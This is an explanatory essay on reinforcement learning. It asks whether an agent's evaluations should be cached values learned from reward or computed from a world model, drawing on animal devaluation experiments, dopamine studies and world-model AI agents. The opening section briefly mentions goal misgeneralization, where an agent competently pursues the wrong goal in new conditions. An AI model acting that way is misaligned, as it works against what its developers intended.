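# Where a learning agent's evaluations should come from: its world model or its value function

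## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, such as a rat, a robot or a game-playing program, learns to act from rewards. The agent has to judge its options before it acts, and it can do this in two broad ways. It can look up a number it has learned for an option from past rewards, or it can predict what the option leads to and judge that outcome. Many artificial agents mix the two, and psychologists and neuroscientists think that people and other animals do too.

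The difference matters most when something changes. An agent whose evaluations are out of date keeps working for an outcome it no longer wants. An agent whose evaluations fixed on the wrong feature of its training may competently pursue the wrong goal in new conditions, even though the training reward was correct (goal misgeneralization). Developers also want to know what an agent values before it acts, which may be easier with one kind of evaluation than the other. The question is therefore whether an agent's evaluations should come from its predictive model of the world or from values trained by reward.

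### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto describe in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent is in a *state*, which must include everything about the past that affects the future, and takes an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The *reward function* is the rule that scores what actually happens, and so supplies the training signal. Sutton and Barto treat it as part of the environment, even when the agent's own body computes it, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

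The agent's goal is a large *return*, the sum of its future rewards. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. The next reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, and the third by γ². With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and with γ = 1 there is no discounting. A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and the actor is the part of the agent that carries it out. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from starting in each state and following that policy. Another version gives the expected return from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. A real agent has only a learned estimate of these quantities, which is also called a value function. The critic is the component that produces this estimate.

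A state's value can be higher or lower than the immediate reward for a move from it, as one of the chapter's examples shows. An agent moves at random over a grid of 25 squares, with γ = 0.9, and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move from square A earns 10 points but puts the agent beside the edge, so A's value is only 8.8. Any move from square B earns 5 points and puts the agent in a better position, so B's value is 5.3.

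The values of neighbouring states constrain one another through the Bellman equation:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\bigr]$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* an action, *r* the reward and *s′* the next state, and *p* is the probability that taking *a* in *s* leads to *s′* and *r*. The value of a state is the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the agent might take and their possible outcomes.

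Much of the dispute is about which side of this equation an agent should store. It can store the left-hand side, one number per state or action, and adjust that number a little whenever it doesn't match experience. The stored number is a *cached value*, and the standard way to learn it is temporal-difference learning. Or the agent can store what it needs to compute the right-hand side, and calculate the value from predicted outcomes when it has to choose. This is planning, or *model-based evaluation*. The two methods overlap because the right-hand side contains the value of the next state. Unless a planner looks ahead to the end, it needs a value for the last state it reaches, which usually comes from a critic.

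The main term on the right-hand side is *p*. A *world model* is an agent's learned approximation of *p*, which predicts what follows from a state or an action. The survey *World Models* (2026) cautions that such a model is not a perfect simulator and is useful only to the extent that it captures the aspects of the environment that matter for prediction and control. The agent also needs a *reward model*, a learned predictor of reward, because it cannot consult the reward function about things that have not happened. The term "reward model" has more than one use. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) contrasts the familiar reward models, which score a system's outputs by human preference, with a model that predicts, before an action runs, what reward the world will return.

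### A lever and a chain

To illustrate these terms, suppose a hungry animal is in a box with a lever and a chain. The lever opens the left tray, which holds pellets worth 10 to the animal. The chain opens the right tray, which holds sugar water worth 6. There is no discounting, and nothing else in the box gives a reward.

The Bellman equation gives the lever a value of 10 and the chain a value of 6. The starting position is worth 10 to an animal that always presses the lever and 8 to one that picks at random, because a state's value depends on what the agent will do there. An animal that relies on cached values needs to store only two numbers, 10 for the lever and 6 for the chain. An animal that evaluates with a model stores the facts that the lever opens the left tray, that the left tray holds pellets, and that pellets are worth 10, along with the corresponding facts for the chain. As long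 as nothing changes, both animals press the lever, so an observer cannot tell them apart.

Two changes can separate them. In the first, called *outcome devaluation*, the pellets lose their worth, perhaps because the animal has eaten them elsewhere and fallen ill. In the second, someone swaps the contents of the trays while the animal watches, and the pellets and sugar water keep their old worth. Either way, the animal learns of the change without touching the lever or the chain, and it should now pull the chain. After the devaluation, the chain yields 6 and the lever nothing. After the swap, the chain yields 10 and the lever 6. The devaluation requires the animal to update what an outcome is worth, whereas the swap requires it to update which action leads to which outcome.

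### What trained it, where it sits, whether it is fresh

People often say that an agent's values "come from reward" or "come from its model". Either phrase can conflate three questions: what signal trained the evaluation, where the agent stores it, and whether the agent looks it up or recomputes it at the time of choice.

The answers can combine in unexpected ways. If reward teaches the animal that pellets are worth 10, and the animal predicts afresh at every choice which action yields pellets, it is recomputing an evaluation that reward trained. Or the animal might spend the night imagining what the lever and the chain lead to, and keep only the two resulting numbers. Those numbers are then cached values, even though its model produced them.

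Something close to the second case exists in software. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that plays ALFWorld, a text game of household chores whose only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end. The agent recomputes its evaluation at each choice. For each of several candidate actions, a world model predicts the next observation, and a critic trained on the game's real outcomes estimates the chance of success from there. Choosing the candidate with the best predicted consequences won 66.4% of games, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote among four candidates.

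The researchers then used these judgements as training labels for the policy and ran the policy alone, without the world model or the critic. Its success rate rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. The trained policy kept most of the benefit of computing the judgements afresh, and the judgements still came, through the critic, from the same final reward. WM-PPO, the full method that Gao and colleagues built on this, also uses only the policy after training. Whether WM-PPO's values sit in the world model depends on which of the three questions you mean.

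The experiment needed two learned parts because predicting the text that follows an action does not show how much the result matters. In a text game, opening a cabinet may produce a long list of objects irrelevant to the task, while heating a mug produces one line of confirmation and satisfies a condition for success. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) likewise observes of its own agents that learning to predict a state does not establish how much future reward it yields. A world model in the plain sense contains no evaluations, so "values in the world model" must refer to something more.

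### Three meanings of "values in the world model"

Most often people mean a *score applied to predicted outcomes*, where the world model predicts the outcomes and a separate rule scores them. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes a very pure case, in which the agent has a picture of its goal. An encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and the model predicts the corresponding list for the end of each candidate plan. The plans are ranked only by the squared distance between the two lists, with smaller distances ranking higher.

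Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a more elaborate design along these lines. LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, proposed a world model that only predicts and a separate cost module with two parts. The first is a hard-wired, untrainable intrinsic cost that measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent. The second is a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost, so the design still relies on a learned value function for some of its evaluations.

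A quite different meaning is a *concept of the good that the model represents*. A model that predicts people well will need to represent what they approve of, because approval affects what they do. An agent can have this concept without being moved by it, just as a historian can predict what a medieval bishop would have condemned without feeling any urge to condemn it. The concept guides the agent only if some further mechanism connects it to choice, for instance by making it what the score measures.

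The remaining meaning, and the most literal, is *preferences written into the model's own predictions*. This is the approach of active inference, a theory with roots in neuroscience in which an agent acts to make its observations match its expectations. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, replace the reward function with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes, so that liking an outcome means assigning it a high probability in advance. They grant that the contrast with reward is "in one sense" false, since a reward function can be read as the logarithm of such a prior, and vice versa. But the two approaches still differ in aim. By their formula, worths of 10 and 6 become prior probabilities of about 98% for pellets and 2% for sugar water. A reward maximizer takes the pellets every time, while an agent that matches its prior has a reason to take the sugar water now and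 then.

Mixing wishes with predictions can cause a known problem called optimistic inference, which Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) discuss in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* A model that takes its goals as given and reasons backwards to its actions leans towards futures in which things happen to go well. Suppose the lever opened its tray only half the time, with nothing gained otherwise. The chain would then be the better bet, at 6 against an expected 5. But when preferences enter the model in this way, each outcome counts in proportion to the exponential of its reward. The lever then comes out ahead by about 27 to 1, because the lucky half of the cases gets so much weight. Nuijten and colleagues adopt a correction from earlier work by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues that penalizes plans relying on luck. With that correction alone, the objective becomes ordinary maximization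 of expected reward. Full active inference adds further terms that favour gathering information.

### Where the line blurs

Many current systems connect the world model and the value function, which have so far been treated separately here. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents DreamerV3, a program whose world model compresses observations into a set of internal variables. The actor and the critic take those variables as input and learn entirely from trajectories that the model simulates. The critic learns from predicted rewards and accounts for reward beyond the 16 steps that the program simulates. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) changes how the world model learns but keeps a critic of this kind.

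Such a critic is hard to place because its evaluations are partly fresh and partly cached. Suppose the animal's critic reads an internal variable that represents what the left tray holds. When the animal sees the swap, its model updates the variable, and the critic's output for the lever can change at once without any new reward. Two cached numbers for lever and chain could not change this way. But the rule that turns "pellets" into 10 was learned from past reward, so if the pellets lose their worth and the variable is still "pellets", the critic's output stays at 10.

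Planning with a world model also depends on the value function. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* calls the world model and the value function "interleaved" because planning over a limited horizon needs a decent value estimate from the start. Without one, planning spreads the critic's early errors into the policy. Its remedy is to train the critic on real returns first, while the actor and the world model stay fixed.

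In some of these systems, the world model can still be distinguished from the value function. In DreamerV2, the predecessor that *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes, the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn. The critic uses the model, but nothing it learns in that phase changes the model's variables.

Definitions only partly settle the matter. In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey centred on robotics, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) allow the state that a world model predicts to be almost anything, from pixels to "decision-equivalent quantities such as rewards and values". They include a critic only if it evaluates predicted transitions, imagined trajectories or the model's uncertainty, and exclude it if it looks only at the current observation. By that rule, the same critic could be included or excluded depending on its input.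 The questions about training signal, storage and recomputation can still be answered for such a system, which is a good reason to prefer them to the label.

### What speaks for each location

One argument for cached values is that looking up a number takes almost no time or computation, while planning many steps ahead takes both, as *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, a paper on human and animal decision-making, points out. The learning rule is also simple. In the actor-critic models that *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* reviews, the critic compares the result with its prediction and moves the stored number a fraction of the way towards the result. A value fitted to real returns also does not depend on an accurate world model, and world models are often inaccurate where the agent lacks experience. In tests on held-out observations, the world model of Gao and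 colleagues was exactly right 99.7% of the time when the observation followed from what the agent had already seen, but 26% of the time when it revealed new objects.

The main argument for using a world model is flexibility. A cached value records only how good an outcome was, not what the outcome was, so when circumstances change quickly the agent has to relearn the value through experience. An agent with a model can immediately work out what a change in one place implies for its choices elsewhere. Cached values can also be wrong when conditions are stable. When Gao and colleagues tested their critic on pairs of actions whose estimated success rates differed, it ranked the better action first in only 57% of pairs, though it did much better when the values it gave the two actions were far apart.

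Another advantage of evaluating through a model is that people can more easily inspect the evaluations. A value of 10 attached to a lever doesn't show that pellets are involved. If an agent keeps its predictions separate from its scoring rule, an inspector can in principle check both what it expects to happen and how highly it scores that outcome. LeCun's hard-wired cost would make the scoring rule even easier to inspect, because its designers would have written it themselves. But this advantage depends on people being able to read the predictions, and many modern world models predict in internal variables that mean nothing to a human reader. The planner that ranks its plans by distance to a goal picture has a very simple scoring rule, but it compares two lists of numbers produced by a neural network.

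## Values cached from past reward

Sutton and Barto introduced temporal-difference learning, the standard way to learn cached values, in the 1980s. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace it to the Rescorla-Wagner model, an older rule from animal psychology in which an animal learns from an outcome only to the extent that the outcome surprises it. Temporal-difference learning makes a new prediction at every time step instead of treating each trial as a whole, as the older rule does.

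### Prediction, error, update

The agent stores a value *V*(*s*) for its current state, which is its prediction of the discounted reward to come. It acts, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new state *s′*, which has a stored value of its own. The agent then checks its old prediction against the reward plus the discounted value of the new state. The difference is the *prediction error*, δ, and the agent corrects the old value by a fraction of it:

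$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The fraction α, between 0 and 1, is the *learning rate*. The same rule works for the stored value of an action. Temporal-difference learning uses only what actually happened next, instead of averaging over everything that might happen as the Bellman equation does, so the agent doesn't need to know the probabilities *p*.

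When the hungry animal with the lever and the chain starts training, all its stored values are zero. Its learning rate is 0.2, and it does not discount later rewards. It presses the lever, the left tray opens, and it eats pellets worth 10. The error is 10, so the value of the open tray rises to 2. The lever's value stays at 0, because the open tray was still worth nothing when the animal reached it. On the second press the open tray is worth 2, so the lever's value rises to 0.4. Value spreads backwards one step at a time, from the reward to the events that lead to it. After enough presses, both values are close to 10.

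### Three worthless pellets

Suppose that training is over, with stored values of 10 for the lever and 6 for the chain, and that an illness outside the box makes the pellets worthless to the animal. Temporal-difference learning changes only the values of states and actions that the animal has just been through, so the lever's value is still 10 and the animal presses the lever when it returns to the box. If the press and the pellet count as one step, each worthless pellet moves the lever's value a fifth of the way to zero, from 10 to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12. The animal has to eat three worthless pellets before the lever's value falls below the chain's.

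Relearning takes longer if the open tray has its own stored value, as it did during training. The tray's value then falls first and the lever's value follows, dropping below 6 only on the seventh press. A higher learning rate would speed up relearning. With a rate of 0.5, and the press and the pellet again counting as one step, one worthless pellet is enough to bring the lever's value below 6. But one stale pellet would then also drive the animal away from a good lever.

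Swapping the contents of the trays causes a worse failure. The lever now yields sugar water, so its stored value falls from 10 to 9.2, then to 8.56, and continues towards 6, but never drops below the 6 stored for the chain. An animal that always picks the action with the higher stored value will therefore keep pressing the lever. To discover that the chain now yields pellets, it would sometimes have to try the action with the lower value.

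### The dopamine signal

Some neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical that affects learning in the regions it reaches. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that many of these neurons in monkeys fire much as δ predicts. As Dudhabhate and Costa recount, 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons fired more when an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted reward appeared. They did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. The formula gives the same pattern. In a fully trained animal, the error is 10 − 10 = 0 when the pellets come and 0 − 10 = −10 when they do not.

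Recordings cannot show that the signal causes learning, so Steinberg and colleagues tested this using an effect called blocking. Once an animal has learned that one cue predicts food, it learns nothing about a second cue later presented with the first, because the food is no longer a surprise. When the researchers activated dopamine neurons in rats, the rats did learn about the second cue.

More recent work looks for the circuit that performs the subtraction. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) used light to stimulate neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine and whose activity resembles a stored value. Although the mice had no training, their dopamine neurons responded to changes in this input. The dopamine neurons' activity rose when the stimulation began, fell when it ended, and stayed slightly below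 baseline while it was constant. The slight drop during constant stimulation is a sign of discounting. With no reward and a constant value of 10, for example, a discount factor of 0.9 gives an error of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. The researchers estimated a discount factor of about 0.53 per second, which is close to one earlier estimate of 0.56 but well below another of about 0.9.

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, which had no value at the time. Such errors could train a world model. Dudhabhate and Costa add that devaluing a particular reward immediately reduces the dopamine response to it, whereas in the classical theory values change only through direct experience. There is good evidence that brains compute the error needed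 to train cached values, but it does not establish that an animal's choices depend on those values; showing that would take a behavioural experiment.

### Devaluing the outcome

*Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) summarizes the design of the classic experiment by Adams and Dickinson (1981). Rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received a different food regardless of what they did. Away from the lever, the experimenters then gave the rats an aversion to one of the two foods by making them ill after they ate it. In the final test, rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed significantly less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Both groups had been ill and had an aversion to one food, so the difference must have come from knowing which food the lever produced.

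The test takes place in *extinction*, which means that pressing the lever no longer delivers pellets. If pellets still arrived, an animal with cached values would stop pressing after eating a few, and would look just like an animal that had predicted the outcome. In extinction, its stored value for pressing also falls with each unrewarded press, but equally fast whether or not the pellets have been devalued. Only an animal that connects the lever with pellets, and pellets with illness, will press less than the control group from the start.

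In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training. Some rats made 100 rewarded presses before the devaluation and others made 500. The rats with 100 presses cut their pressing for the devalued food. The rats with 500 pressed as much as rats whose food had kept its value. Moderately trained rats thus behaved as if they were predicting the outcome, and overtrained rats as if they had stored a number for the lever and forgotten what it stood for. The usual name for the overtrained behaviour is a *habit*, and for the flexible kind *goal-directed* action. (Changing an animal's bodily state, say from hungry to full, is a different matter: Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal directed action*, argue that the animal must first experience the food in its new state.)

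### How well the overtraining effect has held up

Researchers have found the effect in rodents many times. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021), mice pressed less for a devalued reward only if their training had been brief. But the amount of training doesn't reliably predict whether animals will be sensitive to devaluation. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), even rats with at least 100 training sessions pressed less for alcohol if they had drunk it beforehand. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats were sensitive to devaluation after 8 days of training, but not after 2 days or 16.

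Other features of the training matter at least as much. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), rats became insensitive to devaluation within a few sessions when the lever's arrival signalled each trial. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), extensively trained rats became insensitive when a reward was available about every 15 seconds, but not when it was available about every 90 seconds.

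Having a choice also seems to keep behaviour goal-directed. Colwill and Rescorla reported in the 1980s that rats trained with two actions and two foods stayed sensitive to devaluation despite extensive training. Klossek and colleagues tested the idea on 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies to play clips from two cartoons. After the researchers devalued one cartoon by showing its clips repeatedly, children who had always had both butterflies on the screen preferred the butterfly that played the other cartoon. Children who had seen one butterfly at a time showed no such preference, even though they had earned about as many clips. Overtraining is an unlikely explanation, since they had earned only about ten clips from each cartoon. Choice does not always keep behaviour goal-directed, however. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats with two levers became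 insensitive to devaluation when each lever had its own signal.

The evidence in adults is weaker. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, a modelling paper, describes the overtraining effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans. Its human evidence includes a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, in which people pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they were tired of it. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but people trained for three days did not. Three later attempts to replicate this result failed. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, by de Wit and colleagues (2018), found no effect of extensive training. The other two, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, found that most participants did not press less for the snack they were tired of, however long they had trained. Both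 teams concluded that the task creates habits within a single day.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of those people still wanted the snack. They replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money, and after training told the participants that gold would now cost them money. Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted their pressing: 31 of the 55 who had trained for one day and 40 of the 52 who had trained for three. If anything, the students who trained longer were more flexible. Those who adjusted least also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant, as did participants in the two earlier studies. These correlations were modest (0.20 to 0.32), so failed devaluation probably explains only part of the apparent habit.

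An announcement about money may also be too easy a test. De Wit and colleagues caution that telling people an outcome has lost its value (instructed devaluation) may make them think deliberately, which overrides any habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which people respond habitually when they have to answer very fast but choose correctly when they have more time. Overtraining may well strengthen people's habits, but this kind of task has not shown it reliably.

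### Habits without values

Even clear insensitivity to what an outcome is worth now does not show that a stored value drives the behaviour. *Habits without values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) presents a model in which habits contain no values. In the model, taking an action makes an animal more likely to take it again in the same situation, whether or not a reward followed. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues note in a book chapter that this idea is close to how William James and other early psychologists understood habit.

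A simple version of the rule shows how this differs from a cached value. Suppose each action has a strength between 0 and 1. Whenever the animal acts, the strength of the chosen action moves a fifth of the way to 1, and the strength of the other moves a fifth of the way to 0. After long training, the lever's strength is 0.9 and the chain's is 0.1. Worthless pellets have no effect on these numbers, and each further press strengthens the lever a little more. Only pulling the chain can weaken the lever. After three pulls the chain leads by 0.54 to 0.46, but something other than the habit has to cause those pulls. *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2019) explains that relearning what an outcome is worth should be enough to change a habit only if the habit is based on value.

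*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a dopamine signal that fits the value-free rule. Mice heard a burst of tones and went to a port on the left or the right for water, depending on whether most of the tones were high or low. In the tail of the striatum, at the back of the structure that contains the nucleus accumbens, dopamine on one side of the brain rose when a mouse moved towards the other side. The response shrank as the mouse learned which way to go for each sound, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar sound. It did not change when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. The researchers call the signal an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it predicted that action.

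Stimulating dopamine release in this region as the mice chose made them more likely to repeat that choice for that sound later in the session, but stimulating it at the moment of reward did not. Switching off neurons in the region did little early in training but disrupted choices more and more once the mice were right about 65% of the time.

Repetition alone cannot explain how the mice learned the task. When Greenstreet and colleagues simulated an agent with only the value-free rule, it kept choosing at random because it had only random choices to repeat. An agent trained by reward prediction errors did learn, and one with both systems learned faster. In the combined model, the reward-trained system found the right action and the value-free system gradually took over executing it.

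How much of ordinary habit works this way is still unknown. The researchers only propose the link to habits, and the same region also responds to threats. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025), dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, the area researchers most often associate with habits, fitted a reward prediction error based on the stimulus. So at least one part of the habit system may receive a signal about value.

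### If the stored thing is a policy

If habits are value-free, an overtrained animal has stored a policy, such as pressing the lever in a particular situation. Reward still shaped that policy, but only indirectly, by determining which action the animal repeated. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that such associations can be thought of as storing an action's long-term value, since the animal first took the action in pursuit of value. This works only if the actions the animal repeats most are also the most valuable. If the chain had been jammed throughout training, the animal would have a strong habit of pressing the lever even if pulling the chain would have been better.

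A policy also contains less information than a value. An agent, or someone inspecting it, can see from stored values of 10 and 6 that the lever is better and by how much, and the agent can weigh that difference against the effort of pressing. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 show only what the agent tends to do, so an inspector who treats them as a measure of what it wants may instead be measuring how often it has taken each action.

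Cached values and value-free policies also need different corrections. Repeated bad outcomes will lower a cached value, but a value-free policy changes only when the agent acts differently. The standard devaluation test cannot distinguish them, because the animal keeps pressing the lever in either case. The test can show whether behaviour depends on predicted outcomes, but not whether behaviour that does not depend on them rests on a stored evaluation.

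The same issue is clearer in artificial agents. An actor-critic program stores both a value function (the critic) and a policy (the actor), but after training the actor can run alone, as it did in the text game of Gao and colleagues. An evaluation once shaped such an agent's behaviour, but the agent no longer consults any evaluation when it chooses.

### What caching buys

Caching is useful despite these weaknesses because it takes little computation. If every step offers two actions, an exhaustive planner that looks ten steps ahead has 1,024 sequences to compare, while an agent with cached values compares two numbers. Learning also takes little computation, because each update needs only the latest reward and two stored values, and the agent can then forget the experience. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) models the balance between the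 two kinds of control as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Thinking ahead is worth the time only if it is likely to improve the choice, and after long training in a stable setting it rarely does.

Slow learning is also useful because it keeps one bad outcome from changing a value too much. At a learning rate of 0.2, one stale pellet lowers the lever's value from 10 to 8, and the animal rightly keeps pressing. Value-free associations can be even more stable. Greenstreet and colleagues cite earlier work on the corresponding brain region in primates, where such associations lasted more than 100 days without reward.

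Finally, a cached value cannot inherit the errors of a world model. Suppose the animal wrongly believes that the lever leads to sugar water and the chain to pellets. If it evaluates its options with that model, it pulls the chain and gets the worse outcome. It presses the lever if it relies on cached values instead, because the lever's value of 10 came from pellets it actually ate.

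## Values computed from predicted outcomes

An animal with a world model does not need a stored number for the lever. When it has to choose, it can work out the lever's value from what it expects the lever to produce and what that outcome is worth to it now:

$$Q(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,V(o)$$

Here *P*(*o* | *a*) is the world model's probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, and *V*(*o*) is the outcome's current worth. The animal multiplies each outcome's probability by its worth, adds up the results for each action, and compares the totals.

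### Both tests in the box

The lever always opens the left tray, so the lever's value is 1 × 10 = 10, and the chain's is 1 × 6 = 6. When illness makes the pellets worthless, the animal changes one entry, the worth of pellets, from 10 to 0. The lever's value is now 1 × 0 = 0 and the chain's is still 6, so the animal pulls the chain on its next visit. With cached values and a learning rate of 0.2, it had to eat three worthless pellets before switching.

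When the animal sees someone swap the contents of the trays, the worth of each outcome stays the same, but the probabilities change. The chain now leads to pellets and immediately scores 10, while the lever scores 6. An animal that always picked the action with the higher cached value would never have found out that the chain is now better.

The same sum works when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the lever opens the left tray 80% of the time and the right tray 20% of the time, and the chain has these probabilities swapped. With the original contents and values, the lever is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 and the chain is worth 6.8. If the pellets lose their value, the lever's value falls to 1.2 and the chain's to 4.8.

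These tests come from an old dispute in animal psychology. Edward Thorndike held that reward makes an animal more likely to repeat an action, whereas Edward Tolman held that the animal learns which outcome the action brings. Only Tolman's account predicts that behaviour will respond both to changes in an outcome's value and to changes in what the action leads to (Drummond and Niv, 2024).

The animal still learns the value of pellets from reward and stores it. But the value is attached to the pellets rather than the lever, so correcting it once changes the value of every action that leads to pellets.

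### Which evaluation takes control

Most outcomes are more than one step away, so a planner usually has to chain predictions together and search a branching tree of possible futures. This takes time and memory, and errors build up along the way. In 2005, *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, by Daw, Niv and Dayan, proposed that the brain runs a planner and a caching (or "model-free") system side by side, and that for each action the animal uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true value, so a bet on a fair coin is risky but its value is not uncertain.

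The planner's values are uncertain because its tree may be wrong and because it cannot follow every branch. *Uncertainty-based competition* represents the second problem as noise that grows with each step of the search. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* points out that this noise stands in for the skipped branches, which the model does not simulate. Cached values are uncertain because they spread back slowly from one state to the one before, but looking them up adds no noise.

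In simulations of a rat pressing a lever and then entering a food tray, the planner's estimates and the cached values started out equally uncertain. The planner's estimates were more certain early on, because each new experience immediately affected its estimates for the whole task. With more training, the cached value of the lever press became more certain than the planner's estimate. The planner's estimate remained more certain for entering the tray, which is only one step from the food. Its estimates also remained more certain when there were two actions and two foods, because the same amount of experience then had to cover more possibilities.

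This matches the classic findings on overtraining and choice in rats. Even overtrained rats seem to respond to devaluation when entering the food tray, although Daw, Niv and Dayan call that evidence less persuasive. They also cite experiments in which overtrained rats still responded to devaluation after damage to the dorsolateral striatum. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, left even moderately trained rats unresponsive to devaluation. Each system can apparently take over when the other fails, which is good evidence that the brain has both.

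However, choosing the less uncertain estimate protects an animal from noise but not from a change that one of its systems can't detect. If the animal falls ill outside the box, nothing happens at the lever, so the lever's cached value remains just as certain even though it is now wrong. An overtrained animal that follows the arbitration rule will act on that value.

How people choose between planning and relying on cached values is still an open question. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (2019), people planned more as a task became more complex, but fell back on cached values when it was also highly uncertain. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, found that disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex made people plan less, while disrupting the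 left did so only in people with low working memory capacity. The two systems may not need to compete. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a 2013 review, notes that a planner could train the cached values on examples from its model instead of taking control itself.

### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment tests an animal once, after training. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that runs a small version of this test on every trial. Seventeen people each did 201 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30%. On that screen they made a second choice, which either won money or did not. The chances of winning drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning.

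The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose symbol A leads to the pink screen 70% of the time and to the blue screen 30% of the time, and symbol B does the reverse. For simplicity, each screen has a single value, and all symbols and screens start at 0.5. A person picks A, lands on blue and wins. With a learning rate of 0.2, the cached value of A rises to 0.6, so a person who relies on cached values should pick A again. A planner instead raises the value of the blue screen to 0.6. A is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. The planner switches to B because B is more likely to lead to blue.

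| Last trial | Cached value | Model-based evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat |

People used both caching and planning. On average, they were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, as caching predicts, but the effect of a win also depended on whether the transition had been usual or rare, as planning predicts. The caching effect was clear in 14 of the 17 people and the planning effect in 10, with 7 people showing both. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two kinds of value, the median weight was 61% on cached values and 39% on computed ones.

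### What can pass for planning

An agent can produce the planner's pattern without predicting anything when it chooses. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* describes two simulated agents that do this, neither of which works out a symbol's value from where it leads. One treats the last trial as a cue and learns rules such as "after a win on blue, pick B". The other infers which screen is currently the good one and has a fixed response for each possibility.

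People also had little reason to plan in the original task, because chance played such a large part. In simulations, a planner won on 55.7% of trials, a simple caching agent on 55.8%, and an agent choosing at random on 50%. Planning had an advantage in a simplified version, where the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the caching agent on 59.4%. This version had 80/20 transitions, no second choice, and chances of winning that switched between 80% and 20%. But even the simple caching agent could show the planner's pattern there, unless the analysis corrected for whether its choice was already a good one. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, likewise showed that fairly small changes in design can make purely caching agents look like planners.

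Planning can also be mistaken for caching. In 2020 Feher da Silva and Hare reported that people who received more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little sign of simple caching. They also showed that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can appear to mix planning and caching. So the 61% in the 2011 study may partly reflect confusion about the task, and is a poor estimate of how much people rely on cached values in general.

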